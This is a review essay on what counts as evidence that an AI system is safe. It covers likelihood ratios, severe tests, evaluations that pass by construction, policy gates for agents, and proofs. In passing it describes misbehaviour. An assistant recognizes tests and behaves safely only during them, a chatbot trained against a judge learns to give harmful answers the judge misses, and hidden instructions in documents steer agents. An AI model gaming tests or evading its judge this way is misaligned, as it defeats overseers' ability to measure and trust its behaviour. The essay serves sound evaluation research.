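# Safety evidence that is true by construction or projected before any measurement

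## What makes a result evidence that an AI system is safe?

AI safety research studies how to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AI alignment is one technical problem within it, that of keeping a highly capable system's objectives and behavior compatible with human values, even when users attack the system or conditions differ from those of its training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines the two terms roughly this way. A typical paper in the field describes a system or a method, such as a way of training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and makes a safety claim, which is a statement that the system or method avoids or reduces some harm. The claim may be sweeping ("the trained model will not help anyone write malware") or modest ("the new training halves the number of harmful answers on a set of 500 requests").

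Authors support safety claims in different ways. They may prove a theorem about an idealized version of the system, run software tests on their code, measure what the system does when people try to misuse it, or predict what a measurement would show. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques Google DeepMind's argument that its AI could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Engineers in older fields expect a mixture of support, and the paper lists the usual ingredients as formal analysis, testing, operational experience, design rationale, process assurance and independent assessment. It faults the company for relying almost entirely on behavioral tests. A safety argument can therefore have too few proofs as well as too few measurements. The remaining problem is that a reader or author may mistake a check that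 a program runs for a finding that it protects people, or mistake forecasts for results.

### The likelihood ratio

Sorting these materials requires a definition of evidence. A standard one comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new information arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out:

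odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

Suppose a reader puts the odds that a model is safe at 1 to 1, and the model then passes a test that safe models pass 99% of the time. If unsafe models also pass it 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the result is no evidence of safety. If unsafe models pass only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.20 = 4.95, the odds become 4.95 to 1, and the probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to about 83%.

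Safe models do equally well on both tests, so the whole difference comes from the unsafe ones. Passing a test can raise a reader's confidence that a model is safe only if failing it would have lowered that confidence. Failing the test that catches unsafe models would have cut the probability of safety from 50% to about 1% (odds of 0.01 to 0.80, or 1 to 80). Failing the test that everything passes would have left it at 50%, since safe and unsafe models fail that test equally rarely.

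Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful behavior. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence about whether a model is safe. Kaur also calculates how much evidence a run with no harmful answers provides on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable model to one in 200, such a run multiplies the odds of safety by about 14, raising a 50% probability of safety to 93%. If both rates are ten times smaller, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3, raising the probability from 50% to 56%. (Kaur puts the unsafe model in the numerator, so the 1.3 appears there as 0.77.) The calculation treats the prompts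 as roughly independent, and prompts that paraphrase each other provide less evidence.

How strongly a passed test supports safety depends on how often an unsafe system would also pass, which is hard to estimate. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that starts from even odds that its coding assistant is misaligned, gives it 1,000 tests, and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, at random, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000. A clean record then brings the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this argument the naïve safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

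The number falls sharply if the assistant instead recognizes tests and writes secure code during them. It then passes every time, so the ratio is 1 and the thousand tests provide no evidence of safety. An intermediate case is an assistant that cannot tell tests from real work and misbehaves at whatever rate lets it do the most damage it can get away with. In the simplest version of the model, that rate is about one task in 1,000, and the assistant passes testing about 37% of the time. A clean record then gives a ratio of about 2.7 and a probability of safety of 73%. Kovařík and colleagues stress that these are toy models, but the company would have the same 1,000 clean results in all three cases and could not tell from them which case applies. Kaur suggests running the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and publishing how often the procedure detects it.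 According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

### Severe tests

Karl Popper reached a similar idea through the philosophy of science. He held that supporting observations are easy to find for virtually any theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, Einstein's theory of relativity impressed him because it was risky. It implied that light bends toward massive bodies, which the physics of the day made very improbable, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 observations could have refuted it. Popper thought psychoanalysis carried no such risk because no human behavior could contradict it. He wanted researchers to decide beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

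The philosopher Deborah Mayo turned this into a requirement on statistical methods. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) starts from the minimum requirement that if a method is practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim, and could hardly have found a flaw had there been one, then the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". Mayo adds that a claim gains support when it passes a severe test, which is one it would probably fail if it were false. She illustrates the opposite with a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints bull's-eyes around the tightest clusters of holes. The holes would be inside the targets even if he were a poor shot, so they are not evidence of good aim.

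For the examples above, severity and the likelihood ratio agree. A test that 99% of unsafe models pass barely tests safety at all, and one that catches four unsafe models in five is fairly severe. The two measures can disagree when someone picks the hypothesis after seeing the data. Mayo takes an example from the statistician Richard Royall, who defended the likelihood ratio as the measure of evidence. Suppose someone shuffles an ordinary deck of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. This result is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the deck is ordinary. But any other card would have favored a matching trick deck by the same factor, so a person reasoning this way will always find strong evidence against an ordinary deck. Royall accepted this and relied on the reader's prior beliefs to correct for it. Mayo thinks the procedure is defective because it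 could not have come out any other way, and that the assessment of the evidence should reflect this.

*Error and Inference* (2011), a Bayesian review of Mayo's philosophy, objects that severity also depends on how probable the results would be if the hypothesis were false, and asks why a Bayes factor, which compares hypotheses by the same kind of ratio, would not suffice. This objection seems right for a test that researchers fixed in advance, and the choice between the two approaches then matters little because both require knowing how often an unsafe system would have passed. Mayo's point has force when researchers chose the claim, the prompts or the scoring after looking at outputs, and the probabilities then have to describe the whole procedure, including those choices.

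*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that, in Mayo's account, severity is a property of a test procedure in a particular experimental setting, and a severe test supports claims only about that setting. For example, a severe test of a chatbot on English requests supports claims only about how it handles English requests.

### Four kinds of result

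A hypothetical paper describes a filter that scores each request to a chatbot for harmfulness, from 0 to 1, and blocks every request that scores above 0.8. The paper claims that the filter keeps harmful requests away from the chatbot, and it reports four things.

| Kind of result | Definition | Example from the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation evidence | Observations showing that code runs and does what its specification says | The authors hand the blocking code a score of 0.9 and confirm that it returns a refusal. |
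| Behavioral evidence | Observations of what a system does under conditions in which it could have done otherwise | The authors send in 1,000 harmful requests, written by people who never saw the filter, and it blocks 870. |
| Result true by construction | A result that follows from the definitions, code or design of a study, whatever the system under study is like | The authors report that no request scoring above 0.8 reached the chatbot. |
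| Projected result | A value or trend that authors expect and have not measured | The authors print a block rate of 95% for requests in Spanish, which they have yet to try. |

Given working code, the blocking rule guarantees that nothing scoring above 0.8 gets through, even if the scores are random numbers. A good filter and a useless one are equally certain to produce that result, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The check on the blocking code is slightly better evidence because it rules out one way for the filter to be useless, but a filter with random scores would pass it too. The 870 blocked requests are stronger evidence, provided that the filter is also shown to let harmless requests through, because a useless filter would be unlikely to do both. Without that second test, the filter might simply block most requests, though one that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,000. The 95%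 is a projection, so there is no observed result to put into the ratio, and it belongs with the odds held before testing.

Proofs are among the results that are true by construction. A correct theorem holds for anything that satisfies its assumptions, but whether a real system satisfies them is a separate question that often has to be settled by observation. Kovařík and colleagues make a similar distinction between testing, which infers a system's properties from examples of its behavior, and formal verification, mathematical proof and reasoning about design, which do not. They expect safety arguments to use both.

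A result's value as evidence can also depend on the claim. If the claim were only that the blocking code obeys its specification, the refusal at 0.9 would be direct evidence for it.

### Showing that something does not happen

Safety claims are harder to support than most claims in AI research. Navaie, who proposes a code of research conduct for the field, attributes this to what researchers have to demonstrate. Mainstream AI research has to show that a system can do something, such as translate, write programs or prove theorems, while safety research has to show that a system does not do certain things even when somebody pushes it to.

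One good example is enough to show that a model has a capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a model completes a task, evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much. A claim that a model never does something, such as "This model never helps anyone build a weapon", is a universal statement of the kind Popper wrote about, which a single counterexample refutes and no number of refusals proves. Navaie adds that the range of possible inputs to a capable system is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests could prove such a claim, and concludes that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests. On this view, the 0.1% of benchmark cases that went wrong are more informative than the 99.9% score.

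Barnett and Thiergart give an example of a model that seemed to lack a capability it had. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original 5% was far below the limit of what the model could do.

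Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to draw out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is missing. Kaur defends safety benchmarks against the charge that they are nearly worthless, but agrees on this point. If the question is whether a model could produce some rare harmful output under any procedure at all, Kaur accepts that a clean run leaves the ratio near 1 however many prompts it contains. Kaur's defense concerns the rate of harmful answers under a stated procedure. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This result does limit how common harmful answers are on such prompts, but it is a much weaker finding than that the model is safe.

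Another consequence of having to show absence is that a broken test can give the same result as a safe system. Suppose the filter paper's evaluation script mistakenly loads an empty file instead of the 1,000 harmful requests. It would report that zero harmful requests reached the chatbot, just as it would for a perfect filter, and the researchers would have no particular reason to look further. If a script with the same bug counted how many exam questions a model answered correctly, it would also report zero, but the researchers would soon go looking for the bug.

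## When is a safety result true by construction, and what is it then worth?

The script that loads an empty file gives a clean result by accident, but other tests give one because of how their authors built them. A test is tautological if its passing result is true by construction, so that no system could fail it. Researchers seldom write such a test on purpose. Usually they build it with something taken from the defense, such as a definition, a list of rules or a piece of code, and that shared part guarantees the pass.

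### How the answer gets into the test

Sometimes the claim only restates a definition. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes software for running AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a file editor. Fixed programs determine whether an agent's work is finished, and one of them accepts a privacy policy as complete if it contains six required phrases. This does test the wording, since a policy may lack a phrase. But suppose a company has an agent rewrite each policy until the program accepts it, then reports that 100% of its finished policies are complete. The rewriting loop guarantees that figure. It would still be correct if a lawyer found half of the policies deficient, because "complete" here means only that a policy contains the six phrases.

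*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) handles a score of this kind better. It proposes a metric for whether the stored records of an agent's decision are enough to reconstruct that decision, which counts how many required fields are present. The authors chose those fields themselves, and they warn that the correctness of that choice is "asserted, not measured" and that nobody should read the score as a safety verdict.

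A test can also take its cases from the rules it is supposed to test. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rule-based software, calls this failure pattern "Circular Evaluation". For example, a team might write a list of forbidden phrases and then have a script build attack prompts from the same list. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) contains a milder case. NOMOS turns an organization's written policy into a gate, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect. One of the paper's two benchmarks came with attacks but no policy, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote the policies themselves. They raise the objection themselves: "of course rules written against known attacks block them". Their best reply is the other benchmark, whose policies other people had written without any attack in mind. They also point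 out that three general rules covered nine attack goals in the banking part of the first benchmark, but concede that this reply is weaker for the other three parts, where several of their policy clauses name what the attacks target.

The test oracle, meaning the rule, program or person that decides whether a test was passed, can also make a result true by construction. If a gate blocks every action that breaks its rules, and the same rules then judge the actions that got through, the count of violations will be zero however bad the rules are. Yu and colleagues call this circular and score the agent with a separate set of rules, written by hand. In simulated retail conversations with the gate switched on, the agent made 582 changes to customer records and orders. The separate rules flagged 40 of them, and the gate's own rules would have flagged one of those 40. *Hybrid AI Patterns* uses the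 name "Self-Judge" for a less complete version of the same fault, in which the model that wrote an answer, or a closely related model, also grades it. The answer can still fail, but any mistake that the writer and the grader share goes unnoticed.

An evaluation can also exclude failures before anyone counts them. Suppose a script discards every run that ends in an error, and the test environment raises an error whenever the agent opens a forbidden file. The remaining runs contain no forbidden access, however often the agent tried. Gates create this problem naturally, because the actions they block never enter the record of actions. In the airline part of the NOMOS experiments, the agent made 353 changes without a gate. With the gate, it made 116, and the gate refused another 226 attempts. Yu and colleagues report all these numbers and explain that their violation rate describes what the agent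 does when it acts, not how often it acts.

A simulation's result is true by construction when it follows directly from what the simulation assumes. Suppose a program has 10,000 artificial agents, each set to misbehave with a probability of 10% when unmonitored and 5% when monitored. The finding that monitoring halves misbehavior then only restates those two settings. A script that prints a hard-coded value has the same fault. The simulation might still be useful for estimating something less obvious, such as how many incidents go unnoticed when reviewers can read only 50 reports a day.

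Simulating agents behind gates is useful because recordings of an agent without a gate may not show how it would fare with one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that an agent may propose a different action after a gate blocks one. Ray calculates the exact tradeoff between safety and usefulness for a small, fully specified model of how the agent responds, and separately reruns real agents with the gate in place. The calculation is correct for the specified model, but only the reruns can show whether agents respond as the model assumes.

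A test is tautological when its construction fixes the system's answer as well as the correct one. Fixing only the correct answer does not spoil a test, and *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends doing so. For example, a tester who plants a fault in a program knows there is a fault to find, but the system under test can still miss it. Training a model on the measure that later scores it is a different problem, because the model can still fail.

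### A filter tested on its own patterns

In a hypothetical example, a company builds a filter from 20 text patterns, each describing a typical phrasing of a harmful request. The filter blocks any prompt that matches a pattern. To test it, the company generates 1,000 prompts with a script that picks one of the 20 patterns at random and fills in the details. The filter blocks all 1,000.

The company then applies a standard rule. If a filter misses a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it misses none of n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n prompts without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n. (Kaur's limit of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts comes from the same calculation.) For 1,000 prompts the limit is 0.3%, and the company advertises a filter that stops at least 99.7% of harmful requests.

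Someone else, who hasn't seen the patterns, now writes 200 harmful prompts. The filter misses 80 of them, and this 40% miss rate (95% interval roughly 33% to 47%) is more than 100 times the advertised limit.

The company's arithmetic was correct. The 3/n rule accounts for only one kind of error, that a small sample may by luck contain none of the prompts the filter would miss. The limit it gives applies only to the pool the prompts came from, which here was everything the script could produce. The filter blocks that entire pool, so its miss rate there is exactly zero, as anyone could have worked out from the code before the first prompt ran. The limit of 0.3% is therefore true, and even a little higher than necessary, but it has no bearing on prompts from anywhere else. With a million generated prompts, the company could have advertised a limit of 0.0003%, and the filter would still have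 missed 80 of the 200.

The 1,000 prompts came from only 20 patterns, so they were arguably not independent, and the sample size should be 20. The rule then gives a limit of 15%, which is higher but still much too low, because the 20 patterns were taken from the filter rather than sampled at random from the ways people phrase harmful requests.

The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. If we replaced the 20 patterns with 20 random dictionary words and had the script generate prompts from those, the new filter would be useless but would still block all 1,000. The result is therefore no evidence that the filter recognizes harmful requests. It is only implementation evidence, which is useful to have before anyone tries the 200 prompts.

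Pooling the two tests would give a less useful number. The filter blocked 1,120 of the 1,200 prompts, or 93%, but the company could raise that rate to any level below 100% by generating more prompts. If the company wrote new patterns to cover the 80 misses and reran the same 200 prompts, the filter would block all 200, but that result would again be true by construction.

### What a proof guarantees

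Proofs are also true by construction, and for some safety claims they are the best support available. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that only a proof can assure the safety of a program and that testing cannot, for the reason Popper gave about universal statements in general. It places the risk that remains after a proof in four conditions on which any such proof depends. Two of them concern whether the mathematical definitions and the schema that connects them to the real case are adequate. If they are not, the formal statement "this program is safe" may be true without meaning what people mean by safety.

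The "Command Gate" theorem of Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, is a compact example. They worry that instructions hidden in a document might steer an agent that reads untrusted documents, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. They therefore treat the language model as untrusted. The designers draw up a finite set A of permitted types of action, such as "retrieve a document" or "send an email", and the model can only propose an action from this set. A function σ takes the action, its parameters and the context (such as who the user is and how confidential the data are) and returns "allow" or "deny". If σ returns "allow", trusted software called an adapter makes the tool call.

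The theorem's stated premises are that σ is deterministic, that every action passes through σ ("complete mediation"), and that no language model takes part in the decision. Its conclusion is that no sequence of language model outputs can cause an action that is outside A or for which σ returns "deny".

The proof takes about one line. If every action passes through the gate, and the gate executes only what σ allows, then nothing that σ denies gets executed. This conclusion nearly restates the premise of complete mediation. The theorem's appeal is that it doesn't depend on the model. It holds whether the model is well trained, badly trained or fully controlled by an attacker, which no number of simulated attacks could establish.

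For the same reason, the theorem contains no information about the model. In a note directly below it, Bhattarai and Vu write that it provides "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM" (large language model). The model may still suggest dangerous things in its text. They also distinguish authorization security, which means that the system takes no action the user or context does not permit, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. For example, the gate will let someone with permission to send emails send a harmful one.

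Anyone using the theorem to support a claim about a deployed system has to check the theorem's premises and some assumptions about the surrounding software that, according to the paper, everyone must be able to trust.

| The guarantee assumes that | Somebody has to find out |
|---|---|
| every privileged action passes through the gate | whether this is so for all of the tools in the deployed system |
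| the code computes σ, and does so deterministically | whether it gives the specified answer across the inputs it will meet |
| the adapters carry out exactly the action that σ allowed | whether each tool call does what the name of the action implies |
| the context is accurate | how often identities, permissions and confidentiality labels are wrong |
| σ denies the actions that people want denied | how much harm the policy covers, and how much legitimate work it stops |

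The theorem itself does not need the last row, since it holds for any σ at all. A safety claim does need it.

Bhattarai and Vu propose criteria for a later evaluation. One is that gated tools should carry out zero forbidden actions on benchmarks of hidden instructions. The theorem already guarantees this if its premises hold, so the benchmarks would test the premises and be a useful check on the implementation. Others are that the gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions and lower the task completion rate by less than 10%. No theorem guarantees either, and the paper sets them as targets without measuring them.

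Some proofs come from a computer that checks every case. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) uses this method, called model checking, on a protocol for publishing research claims. The checker explored ten small models of the protocol and found no violation in 110,764 distinct states. A broken checker would also find no violation, so the paper also tests 76 deliberately unsafe configurations, which produced the violations or blind spots declared in advance. The paper prints a "claim ceiling" next to the result, stating that it covers only the named finite configurations and is not a general theorem about the protocol.

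### A gate that blocks everything is sound

A gate can satisfy a guarantee like the Command Gate theorem's and still be worthless. Ray's definitions make this precise. In them, a policy is a rule that a finite sequence of actions can break, such as "never pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day".

- A gate is **sound** if, whatever actions the agent proposes, the ones that take effect never break the policy.
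- It is **transparent** if it leaves an agent alone whenever all of the agent's proposals comply with the policy.
- Its **utility loss** is the probability that it blocks or changes an action, given that the action complies.

A gate that blocks everything is sound, because no action takes effect and so none can break the policy. But it also blocks every compliant action, so its utility loss is 1, the worst possible value. A gate that allows everything is perfectly transparent, with a utility loss of 0, but it is not sound. If a paper reports only that no forbidden action got through, readers therefore can't tell whether the gate is excellent or blocks everything.

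For some policies, a gate can be both sound and transparent. To enforce the daily payment limit, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and refuses exactly those payments that would push the total over the limit. Ray proves that this works whenever the gate can determine from the actions so far whether the next one would break the policy. It does not work for a rule such as "never email personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list", because a program has to judge what counts as personal information and will sometimes be wrong. A stricter setting then blocks more harmless emails, and a looser one misses more violations. The severity of this tradeoff depends on how accurate the judgments are, which can only be determined by measurement.

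Statistical guarantees can be empty in the same way. Ray considers conformal calibration, which uses a sample of known violations to set a blocking threshold that keeps the chance of missing a new violation of the same kind below a chosen level. Ray notes that the method may meet this guarantee by blocking everything. Small samples make this likely. With 19 known violations, the standard version can guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 20 only by blocking everything.

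This happens in practice too. NOMOS uses a language model to translate policies into rules, and Yu and colleagues recorded its errors. One instruction was to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication. The rule was sound, but it made serving any customer impossible. Another instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send them. When Yu and colleagues replayed this rule on recorded conversations that had ended successfully, it refused 47 of 49 payment requests. They caught both errors before the main experiments.

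A third example does appear in the results. In a simulated workplace on the messaging service Slack, one automatic repair to the rules reduced the attacks the agent carried out from 15 in 105 attempts to none. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### What remains to be measured once a rule is enforced

A sensible measure has to count safety and usefulness together. Yu and colleagues measure "safe completion", the share of simulated conversations in which the agent completes the customer's task, as scored by the benchmark, and makes no change that the separate, hand-written rules flag as a violation. A gate that blocks everything doesn't automatically score well on this measure, and neither does one that allows everything.

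They measured it on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, running 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. One clause of the policies mattered a great deal: the agent must get the customer's confirmation before making a change. It is somewhat unclear whether a single "yes" covers one change or a whole batch that the agent has announced, and they report results under both readings.

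| Tasks | Reading of the confirmation clause | Safe completion without the gate | With the gate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | one "yes" per change | 32.4% | 47.6% | 15.2 (7.2 to 24.0) |
| Airline | one "yes" per batch | 35.6% | 47.6% | 12.0 (4.0 to 20.8) |
| Retail | one "yes" per change | 41.0% | 47.8% | 6.8 (2.0 to 11.8) |
| Retail | one "yes" per batch | 47.1% | 47.8% | 0.7 (−4.6 to 5.9) |

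The airline gain holds under either reading of the policy, but the retail gain depends on the stricter one, which the paper considers closer to the policy's wording. Without the gate, 239 retail conversations ended in success, and 52 of those contained a violation. Most of the 52 were cases where the agent made a second change after a single "yes". Under the looser reading these are not violations, so the gate has almost nothing left to improve. With the gate, retail task success, ignoring violations, fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

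The gate enforced its rules equally strictly in all four rows, so these results cannot be inferred from enforcement alone. The rows differed in how often the agent had been breaking rules that the scorers checked, and in whether it could still finish the task after a refusal.

The separate rules also needed checking, so Yu and colleagues had another language model review 160 of the agent's changes. It agreed with the rules only about as often as chance would predict. The researchers examined the 77 disagreements over clauses that the rules cover. They attributed 30 to errors by the reviewing model, 43 to differences of interpretation and 3 to genuine gaps in the rules, and left 1 unresolved. They closed the gaps with two new rules. These caught violations that the gate had allowed because it had no equivalent of either rule, and the violation rate for retail with the gate on rose from 3.3%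 to 6.9%.

The paper repeats the airline experiment with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the results suggest that a passive agent can score higher on safe completion than one might expect. Safe completion rose from 18.4% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 changes in all 250 conversations with the gate on. It completed 117 tasks, so at least 89 of them must have required no change, presumably because the right response was to turn the customer down. A gate that blocked every change would do fairly well on such tasks and would make a good baseline for comparison.

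Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied simpler gates on the same airline tasks. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error. In their experiments, 78% of failures were silent in this way. They claim only that gates can prevent a measurable share of these failures where tools are this permissive, a program can decide from the records whether the policy allows a change, and the benchmark checks the final state of the records. They do not claim to solve agent safety or to guarantee that the agent succeeds.

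With four hand-written gates, the success rate of an inexpensive model, GPT-4o mini, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 4.0 to 21.2 points. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Success rose by 19.2 points on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something at least once, and by 5.0 points on the other 24, which could be chance. This pattern is consistent with the gates causing the improvement.

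Reddy and colleagues also ran two negative controls, which are tests where the effect should be absent. The retail tools of τ²-bench already refuse many forbidden requests, so gates that repeat those checks should add little. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 of 64 with them. On the second control, a tool-use benchmark called BFCL, the gate blocked nothing in 200 cases, and the success rates were 52.5% and 51.0%. The gates therefore helped only where the explanation predicted they would. The retail gain in the NOMOS experiments is consistent with this result because NOMOS mostly blocked changes that the customer had not confirmed (84% of its refusals in retail), whereas the checks built into the retail tools concern matters such as whether an order is still pending.

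The study audited each gate by checking whether the benchmark's reference solutions make the changes that the gate blocked. The cancellation gate blocked 161 changes, none of which the reference solutions make. The baggage gate blocked 42, of which 40 were changes the agent should have made. Both gates always enforced their rules, but the baggage rule was wrong for nearly every change it blocked.

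Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks. They repeated the experiment with new seeds but no new tasks, so the repetition cannot show that the gates would help with other tasks. They also point out that a gate tells the agent why it has refused, so some of the improvement may come from this explanation rather than from the blocking.

### A guarantee and a measurement side by side

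Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives an example of how to report a result that is true by construction. The paper is again about software that checks whether agents follow rules. A short program can check some rules ("keep the logs for 24 months"), but others need judgment ("the disclosure must be adequate"), and somebody has to decide which rules are which. If the system treats a rule that needs judgment as one a program can check, it will certify compliance that nobody has assessed.

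An early version of Rhodes's system had a language model write a small program for each rule. The system adopted a program only if its verdicts matched those of a reference judge, another language model, on a set of held-out cases. In a trial on artificial data, the system automated about a third of the checks and missed no violations through bad sorting. Rhodes writes that this safety property "holds by construction rather than empirically", because the system rejects any program that disagrees with the judge. Rhodes presents the trial as preliminary, reports it in an appendix and bases no claim in the main text on it. The construction did not guarantee accuracy. Rhodes had set a limit of 2 points on the loss of accuracy compared with sending everything to the judge, but the system lost about 5, all by flagging too much.

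Rhodes also ran this kind of sorting on rules from the European Union's AI Act, so the guarantee can be compared with a measurement. At the strictest setting, the system adopted programs for 43 of 173 rules. According to reference labels, which a language model assigned and which may themselves be wrong, 9 of those 43 rules needed judgment. The construction guaranteed agreement with the judge on the cases used for selection, but the judge could still be wrong about which rules a program can settle.

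Even the 34 correct decisions are less impressive than they look. For 16 of the 43 rules, the judge gave the same verdict in every case, so a program that always returned that verdict would have matched the judge perfectly. Of the other 27, two thirds were rules that a program can settle, compared with 62% of all such rules before any selection. Rhodes concludes that agreement with the judge shows whether a program's verdicts are reproducible, not whether the rule was suitable for a program.

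### A guarantee about a trained predictor

The guarantees so far concern software around a model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attempts a more ambitious guarantee, about what training produces. It proposes an AI system that only estimates how probable statements are, given its data, and has no stake in the consequences of its answers. A guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

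They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen threshold, compared with giving no answers at all. The theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The definitions of R and C sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, the error that training tries to reduce. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

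The proof is that, after training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C times what it was before, and therefore at most C × R, so an average over the bands is also at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 100 (both numbers are invented), the probability would be at most one in 10,000. If C were a million, the limit would be 1, which is true of any probability.

Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as "algebraic" once one grants the assumption about C. Its value as a safety argument depends on the following assumptions:

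- **Training does not favor dangerous predictors much.** C has to be small enough for the product to be small. The authors expect this because they forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers, so that nothing steers training toward harm. This prohibition is a reason to believe that C is small and plays no part in the algebra.
- **Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss.** The argument is that serious harm would require many mistaken answers that fit together, and that few of the possible patterns of error do so. Harm from a single honest mistake is outside the scope of the theorem, as is deliberate misuse.
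- **The data and the starting assumptions are neutral.** Nobody has arranged them so that an honest predictor would steer people toward harm.
- **A perfect predictor would be safe behind the guardrail.** This does not follow from checking answers one at a time, since many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk.

The theorem also measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data. If the data contain no evidence of a danger, a predictor can count as safe and still contribute to it.

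This argument is far from yielding a number. Bengio and colleagues write that neither C nor R is directly computable in practice, and they specify the step that prepares the training data only as a list of requirements. They also describe an experiment that could count against the argument, in which researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, sort them by loss and search each band of losses for dangerous ones. Finding many in a narrow band would refute the claim that R is small.

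Finding none would not prove it, as the paper says, but it would be some evidence if the search was a severe test. The low-loss bands would be the hardest to search. R refers to networks before training, and a network with random settings almost never predicts well, so ordinary sampling would find hardly any examples in the bands where a finished predictor is supposed to end up.

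## How can the design of a test decide a measured result?

No system can fail a tautological test. Many other safety results come from tests that a system could have failed, but whose design made a good score likely whether or not the system had become safer. This happens mainly when researchers train a model on the same measure they later test it with, or when their score measures something other than the property it is named after.

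### Training on the measure

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give fewer harmful answers. It uses a second language model as a judge, which flags any answer that looks harmful. During training, the chatbot receives a penalty for every flagged answer. The company then tests the chatbot with the same judge and also pays human raters to read the test answers. For simplicity, assume that the raters are always right and that the judge never flags a harmless answer.

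| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 100 | 100 |
| Answers the judge flags | 10 | 1 |
| Answers the human raters find harmful | 15 | 12 |
| Harmful answers the judge misses | 5 | 11 |
| Share of harmful answers the judge catches | 67% | 8% |

The judge counted 90% fewer harmful answers, but the raters counted only 20% fewer. The chatbot could avoid the penalty either by giving harmless answers or by giving harmful ones in a form the judge overlooks. The judge flagged nine fewer answers, but the raters found only three fewer harmful ones, so most of the measured improvement came from the judge missing more harmful answers.

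Checking the judge before training would not have prevented this. A company that measured the 67% catch rate in advance could have corrected for it by dividing the one remaining flag by 0.67, which gives an estimate of 1.5 harmful answers per 100. That estimate is far below the real number, 12, because the catch rate fell sharply during training. Significance tests don't help either, because the fall from 10 flags to 1 is statistically significant (p is about 0.01), even though the fall from 15 harmful answers to 12 could easily be chance.

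The judge's count fell from 10 to 1. Training could have failed to lower the count, so the fall is good evidence that training reduced what it penalized, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot does less harm.

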